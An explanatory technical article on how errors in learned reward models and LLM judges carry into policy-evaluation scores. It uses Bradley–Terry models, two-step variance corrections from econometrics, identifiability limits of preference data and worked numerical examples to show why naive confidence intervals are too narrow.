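# How errors in a learned reward carry into policy evaluation

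## What does it mean to score a policy with a learned reward?

Most open-ended requests to a language model have no answer key. People can say which of two answers is better, or whether a single answer is acceptable, but their time is expensive and an evaluation may involve thousands of answers. Developers and outside evaluators therefore use another model to do most of the grading. This grader makes mistakes, so a published score depends on its errors as well as on which answers were sampled. The error bar beside the score usually covers only the sampling uncertainty.

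The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, sets out best practices for automatic grading in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network describes automated evaluations as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. It asks evaluators to check the grader's bias and calibration, and to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The document does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who finds that a grader is biased must look elsewhere to work out how the bias affects the reported score.

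Scoring a policy with a learned reward is a problem of statistical estimation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey the training method of that name, in which developers fit a model of human preferences and then train a language model to score well on it. They ask which quantity in such a system is uncertain: a parameter of the fitted preferences, the probability that one answer beats another, a ranking of models, or the value of a policy. An evaluation score usually estimates the value of a policy.

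### Policies, rewards and values

A policy is a system that produces a response to each prompt, such as a language model with fixed settings. In symbols, π(y | x) is the probability that policy π gives response y to prompt x. The true reward r*(x, y) is the quality of that response according to whatever judgement the evaluator takes as the target, usually a human one. The policy value is the average true reward of the policy's responses over a stated population of prompts:

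V(π) = E[ r*(x, y) ], with x drawn from the prompt population and y drawn from π(· | x).

If r* is 1 for a response that trained reviewers would accept and 0 otherwise, V(π) is the share of π's responses that they would accept if they read them all.

The definition leaves the evaluator to decide which prompts and which people count. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and leave open whether the target should be an average preference, a subgroup's preference or some compromise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that people agree or that a protocol settles their disagreements in advance. An evaluation needs some rule of this kind, because without one there is no single true value to compare a score with.

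Measuring r* for every response is impractical, so evaluators use a learned reward r̂, a fitted function that scores responses in place of people. Some learned rewards are reward models, trained on preference comparisons made by humans or AI. Others are LLM judges, language models prompted to grade or compare responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes judges that compare several responses and pick the best from judges that grade each response alone against a rubric or answer key.

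### Learning a reward from comparisons

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person preferred that answer. The second answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the record doesn't show why the person chose it.

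To turn such choices into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the reward difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])).

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.82, so about 82 in 100 annotators would choose the Ramaphosa answer. Training starts from the recorded choices and fits the function r that makes them as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. If 82 in 100 annotators had picked the Ramaphosa answer, the best-fitting difference would be about 1.5.

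Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same predicted probability of 0.82. Comparisons between responses to one prompt provide information only about differences in reward. The zero point could vary from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted choice, so an average learned reward of 1.3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

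### The usual pipeline

An evaluator who trains a reward model collects m comparisons and fits r̂ to them. The evaluator then draws n prompts, has the policy answer each one, scores the n responses and reports their mean:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ).

An evaluator who uses an LLM judge skips the collecting and fitting steps and starts with a finished grader. Either way, the result is called a plug-in estimate because it uses r̂ in place of r*. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) analysed essentially the same estimator, which they called the "direct method", for problems such as choosing which advertisement to show a visitor.

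The evaluator may report a standard error alongside the mean, calculated as the standard deviation of the n scores divided by √n. If the evaluation were repeated many times with fresh prompts and the same grader, the reported means would vary. Their variance is the average squared distance from their own centre, and its square root, the standard error, gives the typical size of the variation. Bias is the distance from that centre to the true value. A 95% confidence interval, usually the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is meant to contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, and the share of repetitions in which it actually does is its coverage. When an estimate has a tiny variance and a large bias, its intervals are narrow and nearly always miss the true value.

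Many evaluations omit even the standard error. Fiedler describes reporting raw judge outputs, with no correction or interval, as common practice. When evaluations do include intervals, they tend to assume that the grader's labels are correct. Lee and colleagues note that Miller's 2024 framework for error bars on language-model evaluations makes this assumption.

### The two parts of the error

Write E_π[r̂] for the average learned reward over all the responses the policy would give. Adding and subtracting it splits the error of the reported score exactly:

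V̂(π) − V(π) = { V̂(π) − E_π[r̂] } + E_π[ r̂ − r* ].

The part in braces is second-step error, which comes from scoring only a finite sample of prompts and responses. Its typical size falls in proportion to 1/√n. The remaining part, E_π[r̂ − r*], is first-step error, the learned reward's average error on this policy's own responses. It does not contain n, so scoring more responses does not change it. Dudík and colleagues showed that this average is the entire bias of the direct method, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) bases its treatment of LLM judges on the same identity.

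Lee and colleagues use a judge that passes 90% of good responses and fails 70% of bad ones. For a policy whose true value is 0.60, the expected score is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.66, a first-step error of +0.06. The table shows how the standard 95% interval changes as n grows, with coverage computed from the normal approximation.

| Responses scored (n) | Half-width of the interval | First-step error | Coverage |
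|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.093 | 0.06 | 76% |
| 400 | 0.046 | 0.06 | 28% |
| 1,600 | 0.023 | 0.06 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.06 | about 0% |

Each extra response narrows the interval around the wrong number. Real judges can do as badly. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Landesberg and Narayan found that intervals from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, partly because the judge's scores were not on the same scale as the target. The target in that experiment was the verdict of a stronger model, GPT-5, whereas a real application would normally use human judgments.

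Only the average error matters here, so large errors on individual responses can cancel. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates a judge that is equally reliable on good and bad responses. Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw average contained the true value far less often than they should have, except when the true value was one half and wrongful passes balanced wrongful failures. An evaluator cannot rely on this balance, because confirming it would require knowing the true value.

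First-step error counts as bias or variance depending on which steps we imagine repeating. If the grader is held fixed, as in Dudík and colleagues' analysis, the error is a bias. If the evaluator collected m new comparisons and refitted r̂ each time, part of the error would vary between repetitions. The evaluator can calculate this variance with two-step estimation theory, but the printed standard error leaves it out.

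### Level, difference and sign

A company with a release threshold needs to know the policy's value. A team deciding whether a better model justifies its cost over the current one needs to know the difference in value between the two. Someone choosing between two models at the same price only needs to know which has the higher value.

A policy's absolute score under a learned reward is trustworthy only if the learned reward is on the same scale as the true reward and its average error on that policy is near zero. A reward model fitted only to comparisons is not on that scale, however accurate it is, because its zero point is arbitrary.

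The first-step error in the difference between policies A and B is E_A[r̂ − r*] − E_B[r̂ − r*]. Any mistake common to both policies cancels, and so does the reward's arbitrary zero point if both answer the same prompts. The cancellation is often incomplete. Lee and colleagues' judge overrates policies with true values below 0.75 and underrates those above it. Policies with true values of 0.60 and 0.90 would get expected scores of 0.66 and 0.84, shrinking the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.18.

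That shrinkage doesn't change the sign of the gap. The sign flips only when the difference in reward errors is opposite in direction to the true gap and larger than it. Suppose policy B has a true value of 0.55 but writes long, polished answers, and the judge passes 90% of its good answers and half of its bad ones. B's expected score is then 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.72, which is higher than the better policy's 0.66. A larger n makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

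Comparisons between closely matched models are the most vulnerable to judge errors. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The true difference in accuracy was only +0.003, but the raw judge scores gave −0.046. Fiedler considers comparing two models more fragile than scoring one, even though shared errors cancel, because a judge may not treat both models' answers alike.

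### Where the reward error comes from

The most familiar source of error is finite data. The m comparisons are a sample of noisy choices, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different r̂. This error shrinks as m grows. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in learned rewards, observes that standard reward models return a single number per response, with no estimate of its uncertainty.

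A wrong model of how people choose leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Suppose half of the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the other half click at random. A true reward difference of 1.5 then produces a 66% preference, and fitting the formula to that preference gives a difference of only 0.66. A true difference of 3.0 comes out as 0.98. Even with unlimited data, the fit understates every gap, and it understates large gaps most. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) reports the same persistent bias in simulations. When a Bradley–Terry model treated all judges as equally reliable, its intervals contained the true values less often as comparisons accumulated, because the intervals narrowed but the bias remained.

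Error also arises when the responses being scored differ in kind from those in the training comparisons. Dudík and colleagues warn that the reward is typically fitted without knowing which policy it will evaluate, so the fit may be poor on the responses that policy usually produces, even if it is good elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of training data in which every rejected response was obviously bad. A reward model trained on such data may learn about format or refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. It could then predict held-out comparisons of the same sort very well and still misjudge a policy whose faults are subtle.

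Landesberg and Narayan stress that a judge's bias can differ between two policies even on identical prompts, because the policies can answer in different styles and the bias can depend on style. Fiedler measured judge quality on biology questions with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge passes plus the share of wrong answers it fails, minus one. A judge that guesses scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. On questions from the same set, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen's answers and 0.09 when judging Gemma's.

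An LLM judge can have all of these errors, but the evaluator did not fit it. For a reward model trained on m comparisons, we can imagine drawing another m, refitting the model, and seeing how far the score moves. An evaluator who uses another company's judge cannot redraw its training data and often does not know what they were. Running the judge twice reveals the randomness in its text generation, but not a consistent bias toward long answers, which affects both runs. The judge's average error on a given policy is a fixed, unknown number with no known sampling distribution.

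Evaluators can at least swap judges to see where they disagree. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models classify 141 items from a safety benchmark. Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 44% of the total variance, compared with 4% for the wording of the judge's prompt. Adding more items averages out this kind of disagreement, but not a judge's general leniency. A mistake that all three judges share never appears as disagreement, so the evaluator needs trusted labels on the policy's own responses to find it.

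## How much uncertainty is lost when the reward is treated as known?

For simple reward models, a formula gives the variance that comes from fitting the reward to a limited set of comparisons, which the reported standard error omits. Econometricians derived it in the 1980s for a problem with the same structure. The formula does not cover an off-the-shelf LLM judge, which the evaluator did not fit.

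### Generated regressors

Economists often want to measure how people respond to something nobody recorded, such as the inflation they expected. A common solution is to fit a forecasting equation and use its predictions in a second regression as if they were data. The econometrician Adrian Pagan named these predictions generated regressors in 1984. Hahn and Ridder (2010), in *The Asymptotic Variance of Semiparametric Estimators with Generated Regressors*, credit Pagan with deriving the variance of the second regression's coefficients, including the part that comes from estimation error in the forecasting equation.

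Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, gave a general method for calculating correct standard errors in two-step models. They pointed out that hypothesis tests which ignore the first step are biased "even in large samples". If both samples double in size, the variance from each step halves, so an interval that includes the variance from only one step is too narrow by the same factor as before.

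Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, applies the method to data on 100 credit card applicants. A logistic regression first predicts whether each application will succeed. The second step uses the predicted probability, along with age, income and monthly spending, to explain the applicant's number of derogatory reports. The naive standard error for the effect of the predicted probability is 3.66, and the Murphy–Topel one is 10.83.

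The correction also affects the coefficient on spending, even though spending is recorded data. That coefficient is 3.4 naive standard errors from zero, which most researchers would call clearly significant, but only 1.6 Murphy–Topel standard errors. Hardin also calculates a "sandwich" standard error, which relies less on the fitted models being correct, and the coefficient is 2.3 of those from zero. In Hardin's simulations with correct models and 1,000 observations, 95% intervals based on either corrected standard error contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

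Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, give a simple way to tell whether a two-step estimate needs a correction for first-step error. If the second step would converge to a wrong answer whenever the first step converged to a slightly wrong one, first-step error adds to the uncertainty, and intervals that ignore it are "not even asymptotically valid". Otherwise the analyst can ignore it. A plug-in estimate needs the correction because a wrong reward gives a wrong policy value.

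### The variance of a value difference

One of the simplest reward models an evaluator could train is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = ηᵀφ(x, y). The features φ(x, y) are a list of numbers that a language model computes from the prompt x and response y, and η is the list of weights. Fitting this reward to Bradley–Terry comparisons is a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses.

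Let u be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison, and let p be the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues give p(1 − p)uuᵀ as the comparison's contribution to the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. A comparison is most informative when the two responses have very different features but annotators are about equally likely to choose either. Let Σ be the inverse of the average contribution over the comparisons. When the number of comparisons, m, is large, the fitted weights η̂ are approximately normal around the true weights, with covariance Σ/m.

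The evaluator then has policies A and B answer the same n prompts. Let Dᵢ be the difference in features between their answers to prompt i. Write D̄ for the average of Dᵢ over the n prompts and d for its average over the whole prompt population. The true difference in value is ηᵀd, and the estimate is η̂ᵀD̄. The error of the estimate is

η̂ᵀD̄ − ηᵀd = ηᵀ(D̄ − d) + (η̂ − η)ᵀd + (η̂ − η)ᵀ(D̄ − d).

The term ηᵀ(D̄ − d) is second-step error, which would remain even if the evaluator knew the true weights. Its variance is s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of the score differences ηᵀDᵢ across prompts. The term (η̂ − η)ᵀd is first-step error: the error in the weights multiplied by the average difference between the policies' features. Its variance is dᵀΣd/m. The last term multiplies two small errors together and shrinks faster than either, so the large-sample formula drops it. If the comparisons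 and the evaluation prompts are separate samples, the other two terms are independent and their variances add:

Var(η̂ᵀD̄) ≈ s²/n + dᵀΣd/m.

Newey and McFadden's general formula gives the same answer. The size of its correction depends on how fast the second-step estimate changes with the first-step parameters, and here that rate is d.

The naive standard error, √(s²/n), omits the term dᵀΣd/m. Scoring more prompts drives s²/n towards zero but doesn't change this term, so the true standard error cannot fall below √(dᵀΣd/m). This minimum is large when the policies differ in a feature that the comparisons rarely varied. Features that both policies have to the same degree cancel out of d and don't contribute to the minimum.

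### A one-feature example

Suppose the reward has a single feature with a true weight of 0.5. The evaluator has 1,000 comparisons, each between two responses whose feature values differ by 1. An annotator prefers the response with more of the feature with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.622. Each comparison has Fisher information 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, so Σ is 1/0.235 = 4.26. The standard error of the fitted weight is √(4.26/1,000) = 0.065.

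Policy A's answers average 0.4 more of the feature than policy B's, so the true difference in value is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The evaluator scores both policies on 10,000 prompts, and the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the second-step standard error is 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. The first-step standard error is 0.4 × 0.065 = 0.026, about five times as large. The combined standard error is √(0.005² + 0.026²) = 0.027.

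The naive 95% interval has a half-width of 1.96 × 0.005 = 0.010, and the correct one has a half-width of 0.052. For an estimate of 0.20, the naive interval runs from 0.19 to 0.21 and the correct one from about 0.15 to 0.25. The table shows the results for other numbers of prompts with the same 1,000 comparisons.

| Prompts scored (n) | Naive half-width | Correct half-width | Coverage of the naive interval |
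|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.111 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.060 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.052 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 3% |

Beyond about 370 prompts, the learned reward contributes more uncertainty than the sample of prompts. For an evaluator with 10,000 prompts, scoring ten times as many would narrow the correct half-width only from 0.052 to 0.051, whereas collecting ten times as many comparisons would narrow it to 0.019. Human comparisons cost more than automatic scores, but even if one comparison cost as much as scoring 100 prompts, the evaluator would get the most precision from a given budget by buying about one comparison for every six prompts.

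Both intervals exclude zero in this example, so the evaluator would rank the policies correctly with either. A wrong conclusion is more likely when the policies trade one feature against another. Suppose policy A also has 0.4 less of a second feature, whose true weight is 0.4, and the evaluator has another 1,000 comparisons that vary only that feature. The true difference in value falls to 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. If the spread of scores stays the same, the naive interval around an estimate of 0.04 runs from 0.03 to 0.05, and the correct one runs from −0.03 to 0.11. An evaluator using the naive interval would conclude that one policy is clearly better, even though the correct interval includes zero.

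An evaluator who reuses the reward model also reuses its error. If the fitted weight in the one-feature model is 0.6, every value difference the evaluator reports will be about a fifth too large. Results for a dozen policies could look consistent with each other and all be wrong by the same factor.

### What the corrected interval still leaves out

The example treats all 1,000 comparisons as independent. If 50 annotators made 20 comparisons each, and each annotator's errors tend to go in the same direction, the comparisons contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 between errors by the same annotator would multiply the first-step variance by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The correct half-width would then be 0.088 instead of 0.052.

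The formula also assumes that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If half of them chose at random, the fitted weight would converge to about 0.25, and a typical two-step interval from 1,000 comparisons would run from 0.05 to 0.15, missing the true difference of 0.20. A sandwich variance would not help, because it corrects the interval's width but does not move its centre.

Dufour and Jasiak (2001), in *Finite Sample Inference Methods for Simultaneous Equations*, warn that the standard corrections for generated regressors, which are variables estimated in a first step, are justified only for large samples and can be extremely unreliable in practice. The risk is greatest when the first step has little information about the variable it predicts. They compared standard intervals with intervals designed to be valid at any sample size. The two largely agreed in a model of Tobin's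 q, a measure of company value, which had 9,285 observations and a strong first step. They differed widely in a model of mathematics achievement, which had 603 observations and a weak first step. Reward learning is a weak first step when the training comparisons barely vary the features on which the policies differ.

### When both steps use the same data

Evaluators sometimes score the same responses that annotators compared. The two errors may then be correlated, and the variance formula needs another term. Let z be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let ψ = Σu(z − p). The error in the fitted weights, η̂ − η, is approximately the average of ψ over the m comparisons. If k prompts appear in both samples, the extra term is

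2k · dᵀc/(nm),

where c is the covariance between ψ and the score difference ηᵀDᵢ on a shared prompt. Murphy and Topel's general formula includes covariance terms of this kind.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, z − p averages zero for any given pair of responses. The score difference depends only on the responses, so c is zero and the simpler formula still holds. Newey and McFadden use the same argument for a standard model of wages, in which the first step predicts who has a job. They show that when the two steps are uncorrelated in this way, the naive variance is too small whenever error in the first step affects the second.

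When the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, z − p can depend on the features, and the covariance c can be positive or negative. If c is negative, the naive standard error could be too large. Newey and McFadden describe one condition that guarantees this, but call the cases that satisfy it "somewhat rare".

Evaluators can avoid the problem by keeping evaluation prompts out of the preference data. This matters more for a flexible reward model because it can memorise the annotators' choices. Its errors on the training responses may then differ greatly from its errors on new ones, and the covariance term does not account for this difference.

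### When the correction vanishes

For the linear reward, dᵀΣd is zero only when d is zero, which means that the two policies have the same average features and therefore the same value. So the naive interval for a value difference is right only when that difference is zero.

The naive interval is also right when an evaluator claims only that policy A outscores policy B on a particular reward model, and not that people would prefer A's answers. The reward is then part of the definition of the score, so the only uncertainty comes from the sample of prompts and responses.

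Some estimators are unaffected by error in the first estimation step. Hahn and Ridder give an example in which the analyst regresses an outcome on a generated regressor and then averages the fitted values. Error in the regressor changes both its values and the fitted coefficients, but the two effects cancel exactly because the fitted values of a regression with a constant always have the same average as the outcomes. A policy evaluator would need trusted labels for the responses to use this result, but the learned reward is used in place of those labels. Orthogonal estimators extend the idea by making the effects of small reward errors cancel to first order.

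### Why neural reward models break the formula

Reward models in use are much larger than the one in the example. Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA 7B produces 4,096 features for each response and LLaMA 70B produces 8,192. With 4,096 weights and only 1,000 comparisons, the information matrix has no inverse, so Σ does not exist. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, which adds billions of parameters.

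A neural network's parameters are also not unique, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of parameters but not the scores. This violates the two-step formula's assumption that the fitted parameters settle around a single true value. The scores may still be well determined, so a workable method has to measure uncertainty in the scores rather than in the parameters.

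To fit so many parameters with limited data, developers regularise the model, for example by penalising large weights or stopping training early. Regularisation makes the fit more stable but biases it. Suppose the developer of the one-feature model subtracts 0.025η² from the log-likelihood of each comparison. Even with unlimited data, the fitted weight would then be 0.41 instead of 0.50, and the estimated value difference 0.165 instead of 0.20. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the weight would fall from 0.065 to 0.053. The two-step interval would therefore be narrower, but it would contain the true difference only about 64% of the time.

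Neural networks can also learn slowly. For the linear reward, four times as many comparisons halve the error in the weights. A network that could represent almost any smooth function may need many more than that to halve its error. An average over many responses can converge faster than the function being averaged, and Hahn and Ridder build on Newey's 1994 general method for finding the variance of such averages. But they do not give the conditions under which the remaining error is small enough to ignore, and those conditions would be hard to check for a large reward model. Liu and colleagues consider it a largely open problem to make valid inferences for rewards that feed into later steps.

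### How the error depends on the preference data

In *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on the error when a neural network learns the reward from m human choices. They study tasks with H steps, in which the evaluator cannot run the policy and has to rely on a log of another policy's behaviour. A second network uses the log to learn how actions lead to later states, working backwards from the last step to estimate the policy's value.

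Their bound on the expected error has one part for the log and one for the human choices. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the part for the human choices is proportional to

H(κ₁ + κ₂) · m^(−a/(2a + 2q)).

Here a measures how smooth the reward function is, and q is the number of underlying features it depends on. As the reward function gets smoother, the exponent approaches −1/2, the same as for the linear model. With a = 2 and q = 4, the exponent is −1/6, so halving this part of the bound would take 64 times as many comparisons.

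The quantity κ₂ measures how well the preference data cover the policy's behaviour. In a one-step task, it limits the ratio of the reward's average error on the policy's answers to its typical (root-mean-square) error on the preference data. Suppose half of a policy's answers are of a kind that makes up only 1% of the preference data, and the reward is wrong only about answers of that kind. A typical error of 0.1 on the preference data would then mean an average error of 0.5 on the policy's answers, a ratio of 5. For a linear reward, the square of κ₂ has the same form as dᵀΣd, with the policy's average features in place of d. The other coverage measure, κ₁, measures how well the log covers the policy's behaviour. Li and colleagues emphasise that the two add rather than multiply, so a gap in the preference data does not amplify a gap in the log.

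Li and colleagues conclude that learning the reward "does not bottleneck the final estimation error", and that evaluation from human preferences can be as efficient as evaluation with observed rewards. Their result differs from the one-feature example, where the reward accounts for 96% of the variance, because their evaluator also has to learn how the environment behaves. If the environment is more complicated than the reward, it is slower to learn and accounts for most of the error. Someone who evaluates a chatbot's single answers has no environment to learn and can generate as many answers as the budget allows, which leaves the reward as the main source of error.

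The theorem also depends on preference data in which annotators choose among two options and a third, fixed option whose reward is defined as zero. The third option removes the reward's arbitrary zero point, but typical preference datasets don't include one. The theorem gives an upper bound with unspecified constants, so evaluators cannot convert it into an error bar. To estimate the uncertainty numerically for a neural reward model, they can refit the model on resampled comparisons and measure how much the score changes.

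## Which differences between policies can preference data settle?

Preference comparisons identify some differences between policies and not others. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it. An evaluator needs to know which differences are identified before calculating an interval. Refitting a reward model on resampled comparisons shows how much the fit depends on the particular sample. It doesn't show whether the comparisons determine a quantity at all, because every refit may give an unidentified quantity the same arbitrary value.

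### The arbitrary zero point

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked which reward functions fit a given kind of feedback equally well when data are unlimited. They pointed out that this ambiguity is harmless if those functions all lead to the same answer in the application. This suggests testing any evaluation by changing the reward in every way that leaves the predicted choices the same and checking whether the reported number changes.

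Preference data can settle the difference in value between policies A and B if both answer prompts from the same population. It can't settle either policy's absolute score because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* proves, the reward's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

If policy A answers medical questions and policy B writes poems, the zero points of their scores no longer cancel, so the difference between the scores is as arbitrary as the scores themselves. For the same reason, we cannot use an ordinary reward model to show that a single policy is better at medicine than at poetry. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning the strength of preferences, similarly argues that learned rewards are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

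Comparisons across prompts would remove most of this freedom. In Skalse and colleagues' setting, where people compare whole sequences of actions, comparing sequences with different starting points leaves only one overall constant undetermined. For a chatbot, annotators would have to judge, for example, whether a good poem is better than a mediocre medical answer, and standard preference datasets don't include such comparisons.

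### The assumed scale

Preference data also don't determine the scale of the reward. Suppose the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is a logistic function of β times the reward difference, where a larger β means more consistent choices. The comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward, so doubling β and halving every reward predicts the same choices. Reward models set β to 1, so reward is in effect measured in units of the annotators' inconsistency.

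If β is the same for every prompt, this convention affects the size of the gap between two policies but not its sign. If β varies, the sign can be wrong too. Suppose A's answers are better by 1 unit on half of the prompts and B's are better by 2 units on the other half, so B is ahead by 0.5 on average. If annotators are three times as consistent on the first half, the fitted differences are 3 and 2, and A appears to be ahead by 0.5.

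More careful annotators would not solve this problem. An annotator who never made a mistake would choose the better response every time, whether it was slightly or far better. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons determine little more than the order of the rewards, while noisy ones also determine the sizes of the differences if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, doubt that anyone can rely on this assumption, because annotation data can rarely be used to check it. They consider another rule, in which annotators pick the first of two responses, worth u₁ and u₂, with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). If annotators pick the first response 75% of the time, the usual formula gives a difference of 1.1. Under the other rule, the same data show only that the first response is worth three times as much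 as the second, so the two could be worth 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.03 and 0.01. Zhao and colleagues prove that under this rule, even with unlimited comparisons, the trained policy can fall short of the best available one by a factor that grows with the number of strategies the model can choose from. The result limits evaluation as well as training, because anyone who could rank every pair of policies correctly could find the best one.

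*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while another gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first has a far higher total. Repeating the comparisons might not reveal how much more the medical fix is worth, because annotators would be nearly unanimous in preferring it but also in preferring the correction of an obvious spelling mistake.

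Whitfill and Slocum measured the sizes directly by asking five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for over 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of data, but the result suggests that people can supply information about size that their choices leave out. Whitfill and Slocum's other argument, that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, is weaker. The model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two responses, and it doesn't restrict how reward differences vary from one pair to another.

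If people prefer policy A's answer to policy B's on every prompt, A has the higher value regardless of the sizes of the differences, so an evaluator needs no assumption about noise. But policies of similar quality usually each win on some prompts. To rank them, the evaluator has to weigh wins against losses, and the weights come from the formula assumed for how people choose.

### When reward errors cancel

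If the Bradley–Terry model holds with the same scale on every prompt, the remaining question is how precisely a finite number of comparisons can estimate the difference in value between two policies. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, first-step error in this difference comes only from features whose averages differ between the policies. For example, a reward model that overvalues length overrates two policies by the same amount if their responses are equally long on average.

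Two policies with the same average value of a feature can still have different average reward errors if the error is not proportional to the feature. Suppose people value extra length only up to 300 words, but the learned reward keeps adding 0.1 for every further 100 words. Policy A always writes 300 words, while policy B writes 100 words half of the time and 500 words the other half. Both average 300 words, but the learned reward overrates B's long answers by 0.2, and so overrates B by 0.1 on average.

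When policies differ on several features, the errors in the weights add up even if the differences in value offset each other. Suppose a reward has two features, detail and caution, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The evaluator's estimates of these weights have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.065, which takes about 1,000 comparisons per feature. On average, policy A's answers have 0.4 more detail and 0.5 less caution than policy B's. The true gap in value is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the estimated gap has a first-step standard error of √((0.4 × 0.065)² + (0.5 × 0.065)²) = 0.042.

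If the second-step standard error is 0.005, an interval based on it alone runs from 0.04 to 0.06, which makes A's lead look certain. But the interval that includes both errors runs from −0.03 to 0.13. If the evaluator repeated the whole process many times with new comparisons, about 12% of the resulting reward models would put B ahead. The evaluator would need roughly six times as many comparisons for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

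The same reward model can settle other comparisons easily. The table shows the typical 95% interval for three pairs of policies, all with a second-step standard error of 0.005.

| Difference in detail | Difference in caution | True gap | First-step standard error | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.042 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| +0.4 | +0.5 | 0.35 | 0.042 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
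| +0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.03 to 0.07 |

The first and last pairs have the same gap, but only the last pair's interval excludes zero, because its two policies are so similar that most of the reward error cancels.

The errors in the two weights may also be correlated. If the more detailed answer in a training comparison was usually also the more cautious one, the data determine the sum of the weights better than either weight alone. A fit that overestimates one weight then tends to underestimate the other, and when one policy is more detailed and the other more cautious, these errors add up in the estimated gap between them. With a correlation of −0.8 and the same standard error for each weight, the first-step standard error of the 0.05 gap would rise from 0.042 to 0.056.

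### Features that never varied

In the extreme case, detail and caution always rise together by the same amount, so the comparisons determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 5 and −4.2 would then fit the comparisons exactly as well as 0.5 and 0.3. The gap between A and B would be 4.1 with the first pair and 0.05 with the second, and other weights with the same sum could make it any number.

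The same problem arises when a single feature never differs between the two responses in a comparison. Suppose that in every training comparison, either both responses were in the user's own language or neither was. Policy A answers in the user's language 10 percentage points more often than B, and the reward gives this feature an unknown weight w. The gap is now 0.05 + 0.1w. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that comparisons identify only those directions of the weight vector that affect reward differences. These comparisons contain no information about w, so the interval for the gap is unbounded in both directions.

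Standard training procedures return a value for w even when the comparisons don't determine it. Gradient descent leaves w at its starting value, or moves it to zero if training penalizes large weights. If the evaluator resamples the comparisons and refits from the same starting point, every refit gives the same w, so the resulting interval can be narrow.

The evaluator needs a limit on w from another source to get a finite interval. If w could safely be assumed to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the gap would lie between 0 and 0.10, ignoring error in the other weights. A few new comparisons would not help much. Ten comparisons that vary the feature by 1, with annotators almost evenly split, would give w a standard error of about 0.63. Even if the other weights were known, the gap would then have a standard error of 0.063, which is more than detail and caution contribute together.

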